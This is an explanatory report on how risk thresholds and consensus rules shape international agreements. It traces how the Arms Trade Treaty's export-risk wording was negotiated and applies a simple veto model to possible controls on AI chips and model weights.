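# Risk thresholds and consensus rules in international agreements on AI

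## What risk thresholds and consensus rules are

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) is a 2013 United Nations agreement on the international trade in conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. Before a government licenses an arms export, it must assess the risk that the weapons could be used to commit serious violations of the laws of war or of human rights, among other harms, and refuse the licence if the risk is high enough. Delegations disagreed about how high the risk had to be. Most of the states that spoke on the point wanted the word "substantial", according to *Breaking New Ground?* (2014), a study of the treaty by the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva. The United Nations text, *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), uses "overriding" instead.

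Accounts differ on how one-sided the debate over "overriding" was. *Honing in on the indispensables in the second draft text* (Prizeman, 2013), a campaigner's report from the final conference, named only France, Iran and the United States as explicit supporters of the word. *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment* (Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues, 2016), part of a legal commentary on the treaty, mentions only "several states" that tried to replace it. Either way, the word stayed in the text despite having few open defenders. A likely reason is that the conference worked under a consensus rule, so it could adopt a text only if no participating state formally objected.

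The same could happen with an international agreement on AI. It would have to set how dangerous a model or a shipment of chips must be before a government has to stop it, and states whose companies lead the field may want a high threshold. If each of them can block the text, the threshold may end up close to what the most reluctant state will accept.

### The five components of a threshold

A risk threshold is the level of risk at which an agreement requires a state to refuse, stop or restrict something. A strict threshold requires this at a low level of risk, and a permissive one only at a high level. A threshold has five components, and negotiators can loosen any of them without changing the adjective in front of "risk", which tends to get the attention.

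One part of a risk threshold is the harm it covers. Article 7 of the ATT lists, among other things, a "serious violation of international humanitarian law", which is the law of armed conflict. The Small Arms Survey notes that most comparable instruments don't include the word "serious", so the ATT arguably requires a graver violation. Drafters can also drop a harm entirely. A draft of July 2011 listed eight harms, and Casey-Maslen and colleagues found that only one of them, damage to the recipient country's development, does not appear in any form in the final treaty.

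A risk threshold also specifies how likely the harm must be, or how much must be known about it. The European Union's 2008 arms export rules oblige member states to deny a licence where there is a "clear risk" of certain kinds of misuse. *Background Paper* (Weizmann 2010), which a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote in her own name, distinguishes how probable the misuse must be from how good the evidence for it must be. The Convention against Torture addresses evidence with the phrase "substantial grounds for believing", which it applies to sending a person to a country where he or she might face torture. The committee that monitors the convention has explained that the risk must rest on more than theory or suspicion but need not be highly probable. Weizmann also doubted that "clear" and "substantial" differ much in practice, which would mean that the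 states that asked for one word and those that asked for the other wanted nearly the same treaty.

The ATT has a separate and more demanding test for the gravest crimes. Under Article 6, a state must refuse a transfer if it has "knowledge" that the arms would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. The degree of certainty this requires is unsettled. Switzerland circulated a reading under which it is enough for a state to have reliable information that gives it substantial grounds to believe the arms would be used this way. Proposals for AI often use a measurable stand-in for likelihood, such as the amount of computation used to train a model (a compute threshold) or what the model can do in tests (a capability threshold).

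Somebody also has to judge whether a case meets the threshold. Under the ATT, the government that wants to permit the sale makes this judgment, because the duty to refuse arises when "the exporting State Party determines" that the risk exists. The assessment has to be objective and non-discriminatory, but the treaty provides no body to review it. By contrast, the West African states' 2006 convention on small arms, as Weizmann describes it, bans transfers but allows exemptions. The president of the regional organisation's commission applies the criteria and sends a confidential opinion to the member states, who confirm or refuse it by consensus. If an exemption needs every member's consent, one objecting state can stop a shipment, so a consensus rule tends to make controls stricter.

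A fourth component is whether the state may weigh benefits against the risk. Wording that permits this is called a balancing clause. Article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether the arms "would contribute to or undermine peace and security", and Casey-Maslen and colleagues think the article appears to allow an export whose good effects on security outweigh the danger of violations. Acheson (2013) reported in *A meaningful ATT is our "overriding" priority* that, according to Liechtenstein's delegation, balancing could let an exporter decide that some other interest counted for more even when the likelihood of crimes was 90%.

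A balancing clause differs from a high threshold because the probability of misuse that triggers refusal changes from case to case. Let *p* be the probability of misuse. Under a plain likelihood test, the exporting state refuses whenever *p* exceeds a fixed level *t*. Under a simple balancing test, it refuses only when *p* × *H* exceeds *B*, where *H* is the size of the harm and *B* is the benefit of going ahead. The threshold for *p* is then *B*/*H*, and the exporting state estimates both numbers. If it estimates the benefit to be at least as large as the harm, the test never requires refusal, because *p* cannot exceed 1.

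The last element is the consequence, which in Article 7 is "shall not authorize". That wording was in doubt for some time. *Rule of law or rule of "interests"?* (Acheson 2012), a campaigner's account of one day's talks in July 2012, lists Austria, Japan, Mexico and others as wanting a flat prohibition once a state finds a substantial risk. The United States rejected both this and a weaker presumption against such exports; its own policy was to exercise "particular restraint". The draft released that evening attached a "presumption against authorization" to substantial risk, so a state would normally refuse the export but could approve it for sufficient reasons. The final treaty instead attaches a firm prohibition to a looser standard of risk, so judging which text is stricter requires comparing both the risk standard and the consequence.

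### Consensus, unanimity and majority voting

InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, defines consensus as adoption without a vote when nobody makes a formal, explicit objection. The presiding officer gauges states' views, asks whether there is consensus and, if no state objects, declares the matter decided. Unanimity is stricter because every state has to vote yes, whereas silence is enough for consensus. A state can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text, as *The meaning of consensus in the context of multilateral disarmament* (2026) points out, and can record its reservations in a statement.

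The last day of the Arms Trade Treaty conference in March 2013 shows the difference between consensus and unanimity. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty by objecting to the text. *The failure of consensus* (Acheson and Fihn, 2013) reports that Bolivia, Cuba, Indonesia and Venezuela also said they would not support it, but did not block it. If the first three had not objected, the treaty could have passed by consensus without the other four's support, but it would still have failed under a unanimity rule.

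A decision can also be unanimous without being made by consensus. In 2018, states reviewing a United Nations programme on small arms voted on disputed paragraphs about ammunition, then adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none. *The application of consensus in multilateral disarmament processes* observes that this was not consensus in the strict sense. According to the UN's own guide, *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, one member's request for a vote is enough to end consensus.

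In 2013, Mexico argued that the United Nations has no definition of consensus, so the president should adopt the treaty despite the three objections. Several states agreed, but Russia and Iran protested, and the president ruled that there was no consensus.

Under a two-thirds rule, no single state has this power. The count usually includes only states "present and voting", which leaves out those that abstain. If 120 states are in the room and 30 abstain, 60 of the remaining 90 votes are enough to adopt the decision.

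Many bodies combine the two methods and allow a vote only after every effort at consensus has failed. At the conferences that review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, the president must first exhaust all efforts at consensus on a matter of substance and then wait 48 hours. A two-thirds majority can then decide, if it includes more than half of the states taking part. No rule defines when efforts at consensus are exhausted. In practice, a rule that permits voting can still work much like a consensus rule. These conferences have never adopted a decision by vote, because most states think that an outcome forced through that way would be politically weak.

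### Stages at which a rule applies

States can choose a different rule for each stage of a treaty, starting with the mandate to negotiate. In the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, even this mandate requires consensus, and the forum has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. The United Nations General Assembly can start a process by vote, as it did for the ATT in 2006, with 153 states in favour, 24 abstaining and only the United States against. A mandate may also set the rule for later stages. The resolution that launched talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons did not, so the Assembly's ordinary rules applied, and the negotiating conference then adopted its own rules, which allowed voting.

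Adoption is when states settle a treaty's final wording. After the block of March 2013, supporters of the ATT took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. This complicates the puzzle of the word "overriding", because the majority adopted wording that delegations had negotiated while any state could still block it.

Treaties are amended later, often under a different decision rule. Under Article 20 of the ATT, the parties could propose amendments only from six years after the treaty took effect, and they can consider proposals only every three years. They must make every effort to reach consensus, but a three-quarters majority can adopt an amendment as a last resort. An adopted amendment binds only the states that accept it.

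Finally, many agreements depend on technical lists of the goods they control. The ATT ties its minimum definitions of most weapons to the descriptions in a United Nations register as they stood when the treaty took effect. The Small Arms Survey warns that if the register expands to include new kinds of weapon, the treaty's definitions will not keep up unless states voluntarily update their own lists or amend the treaty. Some export control groups instead revise their lists regularly, and their decision rules affect how quickly the controls follow the technology. For AI, updating limits could matter as much as adopting them, since a limit expressed in training computation may go out of date within a few years.

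### How a state becomes bound

Adopting a treaty does not legally bind any state to it. A government first signs the treaty to signal support and then ratifies it, usually after approval at home. Ratification makes the state a party, legally bound once the treaty is in force. Sixty-seven states signed the ATT on 3 June 2013, the day it opened for signature. It entered into force on 24 December 2014, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification, as the treaty required. Before then, a state could declare that it would apply Articles 6 and 7 provisionally, as Spain did when it signed.

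Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Casey-Maslen and colleagues cite, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Acheson and Fihn use this rule to argue against consensus. They reason that a government that dislikes a treaty can decline to ratify it, so its sovereignty does not require the power to block the treaty for everyone else. But a strict threshold does not restrict the exports of a major supplier that declines to join. Defenders of consensus say that it secures the participation of such states, which matters because the treaty cannot bind them without their consent.

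### Transfer and release

For weapons, a transfer is mainly a physical event. Article 2 of the Arms Trade Treaty defines "transfer" as export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering, though the risk assessment in Article 7 applies only to exports. The treaty does not cover arms that a state ships to its own forces abroad and continues to own. It is unclear whether the treaty covers gifts and loans, because China resisted naming them and the drafters left them out. An early draft also included "technology transfer", but the final text does not.

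The ordinary idea of an export fits AI chips fairly well because they are physical goods. It does not obviously cover remote access, where a customer abroad rents computing power from a data centre and no chip crosses a border. It fits model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training, even less well, because they are a file and whoever sends a copy keeps the original. An agreement would have to specify whether a transfer includes copying weights to a foreign server, and whether it includes letting foreign users query a model whose weights remain in the home country.

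Release means making a model available to the public, either as an online service or by publishing the weights. Publishing the weights is called an open-weight release, and it lets anyone run or modify the model. Much of the ATT's procedure cannot be applied to open-weight releases. Under the ATT, an exporting government can ask the importing state for information, examine the buyer, and revoke a licence before the next delivery if it learns something new. Published weights have no particular buyer and cannot be recalled, so a government has to judge the risk once, before release, for every possible user.

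## How a veto affects the strictness of a threshold

Suppose five states are negotiating a threshold, *t*, between 0 and 1. Each state would have to refuse an export if the probability of misuse were above *t*, so a lower *t* is stricter. If the talks fail, no state has to refuse any export, which is equivalent to *t* = 1. Real negotiations are much more complicated, but this example is enough to show how one state's power to block a text can affect the threshold.

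### The strictest text that every state accepts

Each state has an ideal threshold, *t*ᵢ, for all exporters. If it dislikes a text in proportion to the text's distance from this ideal, in either direction, it accepts any text that is no further from the ideal than failure is. Failure is at 1, a distance of 1 − *t*ᵢ from the ideal, so the strictest threshold the state will accept is *t*ᵢ − (1 − *t*ᵢ), or 2*t*ᵢ − 1. A state whose ideal is 0.5 or lower accepts any threshold, because even a ban on all exports is no worse for it than failure.

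| State | Ideal threshold | Strictest threshold it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Under a consensus rule, the strictest threshold the five states can adopt is 0.8, because E would block anything lower. If only four states have to agree, the strictest possible threshold is 0.2. E's veto therefore raises the strictest possible threshold by 0.6, even though the other four states' preferred thresholds average less than 0.4.

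These numbers are the strictest possible thresholds, and the actual texts would probably be more permissive. Under consensus, the five states could settle anywhere from 0.8, the end of the range the other four prefer, to E's ideal of 0.9. The four-state text would probably also set a threshold above 0.2, since only A wants one that strict.

Adding a sixth state to the consensus can raise the limit or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, examines a related worry that an international regime may become less able to promote cooperation as it gains members.

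### What each treaty would stop

A strict treaty does not restrict a state that stays out, so the comparison also depends on who joins. Suppose that the risks of exports range evenly from 0 to 1, that every state sells the same mix, and that members obey the treaty. A treaty with threshold *t* then stops a share 1 − *t* of its members' exports. The consensus treaty, with a threshold of 0.8, stops 20% of all exports. The four-state treaty, with a threshold of 0.2, stops 80% of its members' exports and none of E's.

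If the absent state, E, holds a share *m* of the market, the four-state treaty stops 0.8 × (1 − *m*) of all exports, which is more than the larger treaty's 20% as long as *m* is below 0.75. This assumes the four states adopt the strictest text they would all accept, which favors the smaller treaty. With a threshold of 0.4 instead, the break-even value of *m* would fall to two thirds, and with 0.6 it would fall to half.

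Buyers can also switch suppliers. If half of the customers the four members turn away buy the same thing from E, the four-state treaty stops only half as much as it would otherwise, and the break-even share falls to 50%. If three quarters switch, the consensus treaty stops at least as much as the four-state treaty, however small E's original share was.

Counting exports also understates what a permissive treaty achieves, because the exports it stops are the most dangerous ones. If risks are spread evenly, the riskiest fifth of exports accounts for 36% of expected misuse, and a treaty with a threshold of 0.2 prevents 96% of the expected misuse of its members' exports. The break-even shares are lower when measured by expected misuse prevented.

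| Refused buyers who switch to E | Break-even market share of E, counting exports stopped | Break-even market share of E, counting misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% |
| A quarter | 67% | 50% |
| Half | 50% | 25% |
| Three quarters | 0% | The consensus treaty always prevents more |

More of the refused buyers probably switch to E when E is large, because a large exporter can replace more of what the others refuse to sell. If the fraction who switch equals E's market share, the two treaties stop the same number of exports when E holds half the market. So the argument for a strict treaty without the reluctant state is strong when that state is a minor supplier or its products are poor substitutes for the others', and much weaker when it is a dominant supplier with spare capacity.

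### Why one state can hold out

The political scientist Arild Underdal called this pattern the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 book on fisheries. Where a measure needs the agreement of all significant parties, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". In the five-state example, that party is E, and the measures acceptable to it start at 0.8. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) lists the law's assumptions: decisions need everyone's consent, governments act rationally on the consequences they expect, and each cares only about its own gains and losses.

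Underdal limited the law to cases in which states judge a measure on its merits, without payments or deals on other subjects. In 1998 he added that only a pivotal state, one that the others can't do without, has real power to block. Hovi and Sprinz note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect after the United States had repudiated it, so even a superpower may not be pivotal. A consensus rule makes every state pivotal when a conference adopts a text. Under a voting rule, a state may still be pivotal if it sells so much that the treaty achieves little without it.

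A state can also gain by pretending to be more reluctant than it is. Suppose E's true ideal is 0.7, so it would accept 0.4 if pressed. If it convinces the others that its ideal is 0.9, they will offer it 0.8. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of their book on constitutional rules, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) argue that bargainers conceal their preferences in this way to get a larger share of the gains, and that unanimity makes this especially worthwhile. They give the example of towns where the owners of 20% of nearby property can block a zoning change. An applicant there needs the consent of 80% of owners, which they consider much easier to get than 100%. If every owner must agree, the most stubborn one can demand the whole value of the deal. Under the 20% rule, a stubborn owner who turns down compensation may not find enough allies to block the change, and then gets nothing.

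The same two economists also made a well-known case for unanimity in *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book. They argue that only this rule guarantees that no participant loses from a collective decision, and that rational people would always choose it if bargaining took no time or effort. If a factory's smoke does its neighbours more harm than cleaning equipment would cost, the neighbours can pay for the equipment and everyone can agree. On this view, a proposal that can't win unanimous support even with compensation isn't worth adopting.

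Such a deal is possible in the five-state example. Moving from 0.8 to 0.4 brings A, B and C each 0.4 closer to their ideals and leaves D equally far from its own. E would need compensation worth 0.4 to be as well off as without a treaty. If the states value these distances equally, A, B and C together gain three times what they would have to pay. So a permissive text may mean that the states missed a better bargain. The theory also has a gap on dangerous exports, because the people harmed have no seat in the negotiation and their losses count only if some government takes them up.

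Under a consensus rule, each state's objection formally has the same effect, but some states can object more easily than others. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines consensus in the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). It finds that states opened rounds of trade talks by bargaining under the legal rules but closed them by using power from outside those rules, which Steinberg describes as "invisibly weighting" the process. The European Community and the United States dominated agenda-setting. In his view, powerful states kept the consensus rule partly because it helped them learn what others wanted before they set the agenda.

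At the end of the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO, the United States and the European Community planned to join the new organisation, accept all its agreements as a single package, and withdraw from their earlier GATT commitments. Countries that refused the package could no longer count on the benefits of those commitments. In the model's terms, the two powers had made the no-agreement outcome worse for everyone else. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues that consensus does not give members equal influence, because they differ in their ability to maintain a veto. A poor country that depends on its trading partners may give way under pressure from them. Pressure may have less effect on governments that are already isolated, which could help explain why Iran, North Korea and Syria were the ones to object in March 2013.

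### Why states agree to unanimity

Governments often accept unanimity even though it lets one state hold out this way. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) argue that they do so because no one can enforce a vote. In their model, a group of governments repeatedly decides whether to take a joint action that works only if all of them take part. Each government privately learns whether its benefit would exceed its cost. Under unanimity, the group acts only when every member gains, so no member has a reason to break its word. Under majority rule, an outvoted government would have to act at a loss, which it will do only if it expects to gain enough from later decisions.

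In one of their examples, two governments each receive a benefit of 1 if both act. Acting costs a government either 0.5 or 1.2. When one has the low cost and the other the high cost, the first gains 0.5 from acting and the second loses 0.2. The joint gain is 0.3, so both would benefit over time from a pact to act whenever either wants to.

The governments can keep the pact only if they care enough about the future. Suppose the two costs are equally likely and each government's cost is independent of the other's. The pact is worth an average of 0.2 per decision to each government. A government with the high cost can save 0.2 by breaking the pact once, but cooperation then ends. It will keep the pact only if it values each future decision at least half as much as the one before it. Governments that discount the future more heavily can sustain only unanimity.

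Maggi and Morelli also find that governments have more reason to defect when the stakes are high. A group may therefore do best to require unanimity on sensitive issues and a majority on technical ones, as the European Union does in many areas. This seems consistent with work by Blake and Payton (2015), summarised in *Lit review of some international organisations*, which found that among about 300 intergovernmental organisations, unanimity was more common in small ones and in those concerned with security.

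The argument applies less directly to treaties, because a state that loses a vote on a treaty's text doesn't have to join. Maggi and Morelli consider a version in which action by only some members is still useful. In that version, if nobody can enforce decisions and governments care little about the future, the best arrangement is for the willing members to go ahead once there are enough of them. This resembles a treaty that is adopted by vote and binds only the states that ratify it. But the version assumes that members who stay out get none of the benefit. An exporter outside an arms treaty benefits from other states' restraint and may also pick up some of their customers, so governments have more reason to stay out than they do in the model.

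### Ways to move a reluctant state

The limit of 0.8 assumes that E cares only about the threshold. Other states can offer it something else or penalize it for blocking. If the offer or penalty is worth *c* to a state, measured on the same scale as the threshold, the strictest threshold it accepts falls from 2*t*ᵢ − 1 to 2*t*ᵢ − 1 − *c*. E's limit is then 0.5 if *c* = 0.3, and 0.2, the same as D's, if *c* = 0.6.

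Side payments are the most direct method. Underdal accepted that they can persuade reluctant parties, and Hovi and Sprinz describe a case in which governments used them indirectly. In the 1980s, the members of the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power and industrial plants under a unanimity rule, and the United Kingdom was the least willing member. The other governments compensated the countries that had sided with the United Kingdom. This left it isolated, and it eventually made concessions and accepted the directive. The payments added to the social pressure on the United Kingdom, because a government that blocks an agreement alone takes all of the blame.

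Payments also give states a reason to exaggerate their reluctance. Maggi and Morelli note that a government that favours an action may vote against it in the hope of compensation. In arms control, payments might also be awkward because they could mean rewarding a government for not selling weapons to people likely to commit atrocities with them.

Linking issues works like a payment, except that the reluctant state receives a concession on another subject instead of money. Trade negotiators can do this easily because they bargain over many goods at once, so a country that loses on textiles may gain on farm products. Delegates to a conference mandated to write one treaty on one kind of export have less to trade. They may end up trading parts of the treaty against each other, for example by accepting a permissive threshold in return for wider coverage of weapons.

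Negotiators can also ask less of the reluctant states. In the early decades of the GATT, the other members didn't expect small developing countries to cut tariffs during trade rounds. These countries still received most of the benefit of other members' cuts, so they had little reason to object. Members could accept this because the exempted markets were small. Exempting a major exporter from a strict threshold would weaken the treaty much more, because that state's exports are the most important ones to cover.

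Vague wording can produce agreement without changing any state's position. If A reads a phrase as 0.3 and E reads it as 0.9, both can accept it. A has a legal basis for its strict policy and may hope that courts and later practice will favour its reading. But E has accepted no limit on its exports beyond the one it already wanted. The Arms Control Association's *How to Reach Consensus on an Arms Trade Treaty*, published before the July 2012 conference, recommended something similar for several terms. It favoured a short treaty that specified what states had to achieve but left much of the implementation to national law, including definitions of words such as "brokering" and "transit".

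### When a veto protects a strict threshold

The model's results also depend on the starting point. Suppose the five states already have a treaty with a threshold of 0.5, and that it stays in force unless they all agree to change it. E would like to loosen the threshold and A, B and C would like to tighten it, but each side would block the other's change. The consensus rule therefore keeps in place a threshold far stricter than E would have accepted if there had been no treaty.

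One of Hovi and Sprinz's main objections to Underdal's law is that it assumes each state goes its own way if talks fail. They argue that the state that wants a rule least can block its adoption, but once the rule exists, the state that wants it most can veto attempts to weaken it. For example, any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but after the Council had imposed them, any permanent member could stop it from lifting them. Similarly, the United Kingdom proposed limiting the powers of the European Court of Justice at a European Union conference in 1996 and 1997, but the proposal failed because treaty changes needed every government's consent.

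A consensus rule favours the status quo, and produces permissive thresholds mainly when the status quo is no control at all. Expiry dates therefore matter a great deal, because if the treaty at 0.5 lapsed after ten years unless all parties renewed it, the no-agreement outcome would return to 1 and E would regain its bargaining power.

The order in which delegates consider proposals can also change the result. Suppose that no treaty exists yet and that the only states are C, with an ideal of 0.4, and D, with an ideal of 0.6. If they vote on 0.4 first, D can reject it, because it knows that C will accept 0.6 rather than get nothing. If they vote on 0.6 first, C can reject it, because D will accept 0.4. The last proposal wins in this example, which follows the reasoning of Hovi and Sprinz. A conference president who presents a single text on the final day has some of the same power. With all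 five states, that power could decide whether the treaty ends up at 0.8 or 0.9, but it couldn't produce 0.4.

### Threats that leave no trace

A blocking state may never have to object. A conference president who knows that E would block any threshold below 0.8 would sensibly draft the text at 0.8. Nobody then objects, and the record shows an agreement that every state joined. E's threat is credible because E prefers no agreement to a stricter text. A bluff could also work if the other states can't tell how reluctant E is.

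Before the negotiations began, the Arms Control Association article warned that a reference to regional arms embargoes would make it very difficult to keep the support of the five permanent members of the Security Council. A drafter who heeded this warning would have left the reference out without any delegation having to object.

The effect of consensus is hard to measure. A permissive text adopted without objections could result from a single state quietly blocking a stricter one, or from most states wanting a permissive text all along. Drafts and speeches help distinguish the two, but they are also part of the bargaining. States that want a strict threshold may ask for more than they expect to get, and reluctant states have reason to overstate their objections.

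Comparing treaties made under different rules may not show the effect of a veto. If governments choose unanimity mainly where the stakes are high, as Maggi and Morelli suggest, treaties made by consensus may be weaker because their subjects are harder. The formal rule also doesn't always match how a body makes decisions. In a database of international environmental agreements cited by Hovi and Sprinz, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of those that states used in practice.

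Cases in which the voting rule changes during negotiations are more informative. Hovi and Sprinz describe one from the late 1980s, when European governments were negotiating under unanimity over whether to require catalytic converters in small cars. The talks had stalled, but after majority voting replaced unanimity, the governments agreed on an ambitious standard. This is fairly good evidence that the voting rule mattered, although Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors contributed.

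### The case for consensus

The most practical argument for consensus is that important states may refuse to negotiate without it. The Arms Control Association article described consensus as critical to winning United States support for the Arms Trade Treaty process in 2009, and suggested that it had also helped bring China and Russia into the talks. It acknowledged the objection that this was too great a concession, because the rule might let states stall the talks and weaken the treaty. In the model, a consensus rule is worth those risks if the states it attracts have a large enough share of the market.

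However, a state that takes part in a negotiation may not ratify the result. E could use its veto to obtain a threshold of 0.8 and then stay out, leaving the other four with a permissive treaty and no control over E. If E had a 50% chance of ratifying and no buyers switched, the consensus treaty would stop more exports on average than the four-state treaty only if E held more than about 86% of the market. Before accepting a permissive text, the other states would want to know how likely the reluctant state is to ratify it, and might ask for some commitment in return.

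Supporters of consensus also expect better compliance. Maggi and Morelli's core argument is that states have less reason to cheat if none has accepted a rule it considers worse than having none. Cheating on risk assessments is hard to detect because outsiders usually can't see the evidence on which a government approved an export. A government that resents a strict threshold might report low probabilities of misuse and keep approving the same exports. If E joined a treaty at 0.2 under pressure and then quietly applied 0.8, its membership would add no more than it would under the permissive treaty. But a state that stays outside a treaty has no obligations under it to break, so the danger of cheating comes mainly from states that join reluctantly.

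The last argument concerns security. Governments may need to arm allies or keep a military technology from a rival, and they don't want other states to decide such things by vote. Consensus lets each of them keep certain subjects out of the text. According to the Arms Control Association article, it was expected to protect national rules on private gun ownership, which many states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, refused to put under international control. Refusing to ratify may not protect a state enough, because the treaty can still affect it, for instance if its suppliers join and stop selling to it. It also has no place in the meetings where the parties decide how to apply the rules.

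Many bodies can vote if consensus fails, and *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* recommends a "visible shadow of a vote" for trade as well. If E expects the other four to adopt 0.4 without it, blocking no longer gives it an outcome of 1. It must either join a text it may still influence or stay out while the others go ahead. How much it will concede depends on how much the others' treaty would harm it if it stayed out. If it expects to gain their customers, the prospect of a vote may not change its position at all.

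## How the Arms Trade Treaty's export threshold was negotiated

The drafts of the Arms Trade Treaty show how one risk threshold changed over two years of bargaining under a consensus rule. When the word "overriding" first appeared, it strengthened a presumption against risky exports. Ten days later it described the risk itself, which raised the level of risk at which a state had to refuse an export.

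### The 2009 mandate

The United States voted against the process in 2006, but in October 2009 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that it would support negotiations as long as the conference worked by consensus. *Arms Trade Treaty* (Bromund 2013), a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, quotes her as saying that consensus would give the treaty the widest possible support and "avoid loopholes" that irresponsible exporters could exploit. The State Department also said, more directly, that consensus would "allow us to protect U.S. equities", meaning American interests.

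Clinton's point about loopholes makes sense if the main danger is that careless exporters will stay outside the treaty and take the business that others turn down. But a consensus rule also lets those exporters demand a loophole in exchange for their agreement.

The General Assembly accepted the American condition. In December 2009 it passed resolution 64/48, which scheduled a four-week conference for 2012. The Arms Control Association counted 151 states in favour. Woolcott, the Australian diplomat who presided over the final conference in 2013, notes in his history *Arms Trade Treaty* that the resolution called for both "the highest possible common international standards" and consensus. A consensus rule limits the standards to those that no state will block.

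Governments that wanted a treaty disagreed about how to work within the consensus rule. The Arms Control Association described two camps after the first preparatory meeting in 2010. One wanted to begin with easy subjects so that the major exporters would not walk out. The other saw no value in a treaty so weak that every country could sign it.

### The chair's paper of July 2011

Roberto García Moritán, an Argentine diplomat, chaired the preparatory talks and later the 2012 conference. On 14 July 2011 he circulated the first text that covered most of what a treaty would need. Liang describes it in *P5 Commits to Arms Trade Negotiations* as an informal paper based on the chair's impressions of what states wanted, not a draft treaty.

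The threshold in this paper was "substantial risk". According to an analysis by the Heritage Foundation, national authorities would consider ten criteria. Two concerned existing obligations, such as United Nations arms embargoes. No transfer should go ahead if there was a substantial risk that it would violate any of the other eight. The foundation dates the paper to March, but it quotes a clause on self-defence that *Assessement of changes in the Chair's paper* (Acheson, 2012) attributes to the version of 14 July 2011. The two sources therefore almost certainly describe the same text.

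It is less clear how firmly the paper obliged a state to refuse an export. France complained the next day that the practical consequences of the risk assessment were still ambiguous, according to *Day 5 of the Third PrepCom* (2011), a blog that followed the talks. But Saferworld, a British campaign group, considered the language on criteria relatively strong.

Several large exporters and importers disliked the paper. The American delegate said they did not see how it moved the discussion forward, though the delegation was more positive a day later. Egypt, India and Pakistan also objected, and Russia thought consensus on the text was very unlikely.

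The Heritage Foundation analysis helps explain the American objection. United States officials already used a balancing test, weighing many considerations together when they decided on an arms sale. They might approve a sale to Saudi Arabia despite its human rights record because they saw the country as a barrier to Iranian influence. The chair's paper proposed a plain likelihood test for each criterion, and failing one was enough to stop the sale. The State Department had said in June 2010 that for regions such as the Middle East it would be hard to write criteria "that can be applied without exception and fit U.S. national security interests". This statement is useful evidence because it comes from the government itself and predates the campaigners' reports of what American delegates said in closed or unrecorded meetings.

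### The drafts of July 2012

García Moritán and the committee chairs produced at least seven texts on the criteria in July 2012.

| Date | Risk | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2011 | "Substantial risk" under any one criterion | No transfer |
| 3 July 2012 | "Substantial risk" | "Strong presumption against authorisation" |
| 16 July | "Substantial risks" | "Overriding presumption against authorization" |
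| 19 July, morning | No level given | Refusal only if the export would violate the treaty or other international law |
| 19 July, evening | "Substantial risks" | "Presumption against authorization" |
| Weekend of 21–22 July | State "may balance the risk against the security imperatives" | Left to the state's judgment |
| 24 July | "Substantial risk" | "Shall not authorize" |
| 26 July | "Overriding risk" | "Shall not authorize" |
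| Final treaty, 2013 | "Overriding risk" | "Shall not authorize" |

Much of the wording comes from *ATT Monitor*, a newsletter that the campaign group Reaching Critical Will published during the talks. The group argued for a strict treaty in its editorials, so it had a reason to stress each draft's weaknesses. Official texts and statements by other organisations confirm most of the phrases the newsletter quoted.

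The paper of 3 July replaced outright refusal with a presumption against approval. It required exporters to take steps to reduce the danger when "authorization is granted despite the existence of a substantial risk" (quoted in Prizeman 2012). Acheson reported that, under one criterion, economic damage to the buyer's country would count only if it would "significantly outweigh the security benefit of the export".

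García Moritán had therefore softened the threshold before the July bargaining over the criteria began. He may have been responding to the 2011 complaints, or expecting the United States to block anything stricter. It is difficult to tell which, because no delegation had to object.

On 16 July the presumption became an "overriding" one, which on an ordinary reading would require an exporter to have very good reasons for going ahead. In *Negotiating an ATT with teeth*, Acheson (2012) still thought it much weaker than a prohibition, because an exporter could comply by documenting that it had assessed the risk, then let a political or economic interest prevail. The ICRC independently raised the same problem in *Arms Trade Treaty* (2012), its statement to the conference on 19 July, objecting that a transfer could proceed despite a substantial risk of serious violations and that the draft did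 not indicate what would justify this.

The first draft of 19 July was even weaker. It moved the list of criteria into a section on national implementation, a change that the five permanent members of the Security Council had proposed a week earlier with support from Brazil, India and Syria. According to Acheson, 18 states and the Caribbean Community joined a statement against the move. Others agreed with them, and by five in the afternoon the chair had put the criteria back, even though each permanent member could have blocked the treaty.

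The presumption also returned that evening, without the word "overriding". Acheson is the main source for the American refusal to accept either "shall not" or a presumption in favour of "particular restraint", but the position is consistent with the State Department's earlier statement and with a 2013 American paper, cited by the Small Arms Survey, which argued that arms transfers could "enhance, rather than undermine, peace and security".

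### The statement by 74 states and the weekend text

On Friday 20 July, 74 governments issued a joint statement asking for a treaty that would prevent transfers that carried a "substantial risk" of serious violations of international law. They also wanted this threshold to cover transfers that could destabilise a region or end up with unauthorised users.

The seven governments that had sponsored the original 2006 resolution were missing from the list. *The risks of balancing acts* (Acheson 2012) reports that some of them thought it was "not the right time". Three of them, Australia, Costa Rica and Japan, had asked for a flat prohibition the day before, so absence from the list does not show a preference for a permissive threshold. The statement therefore somewhat understates the support for a strict text.

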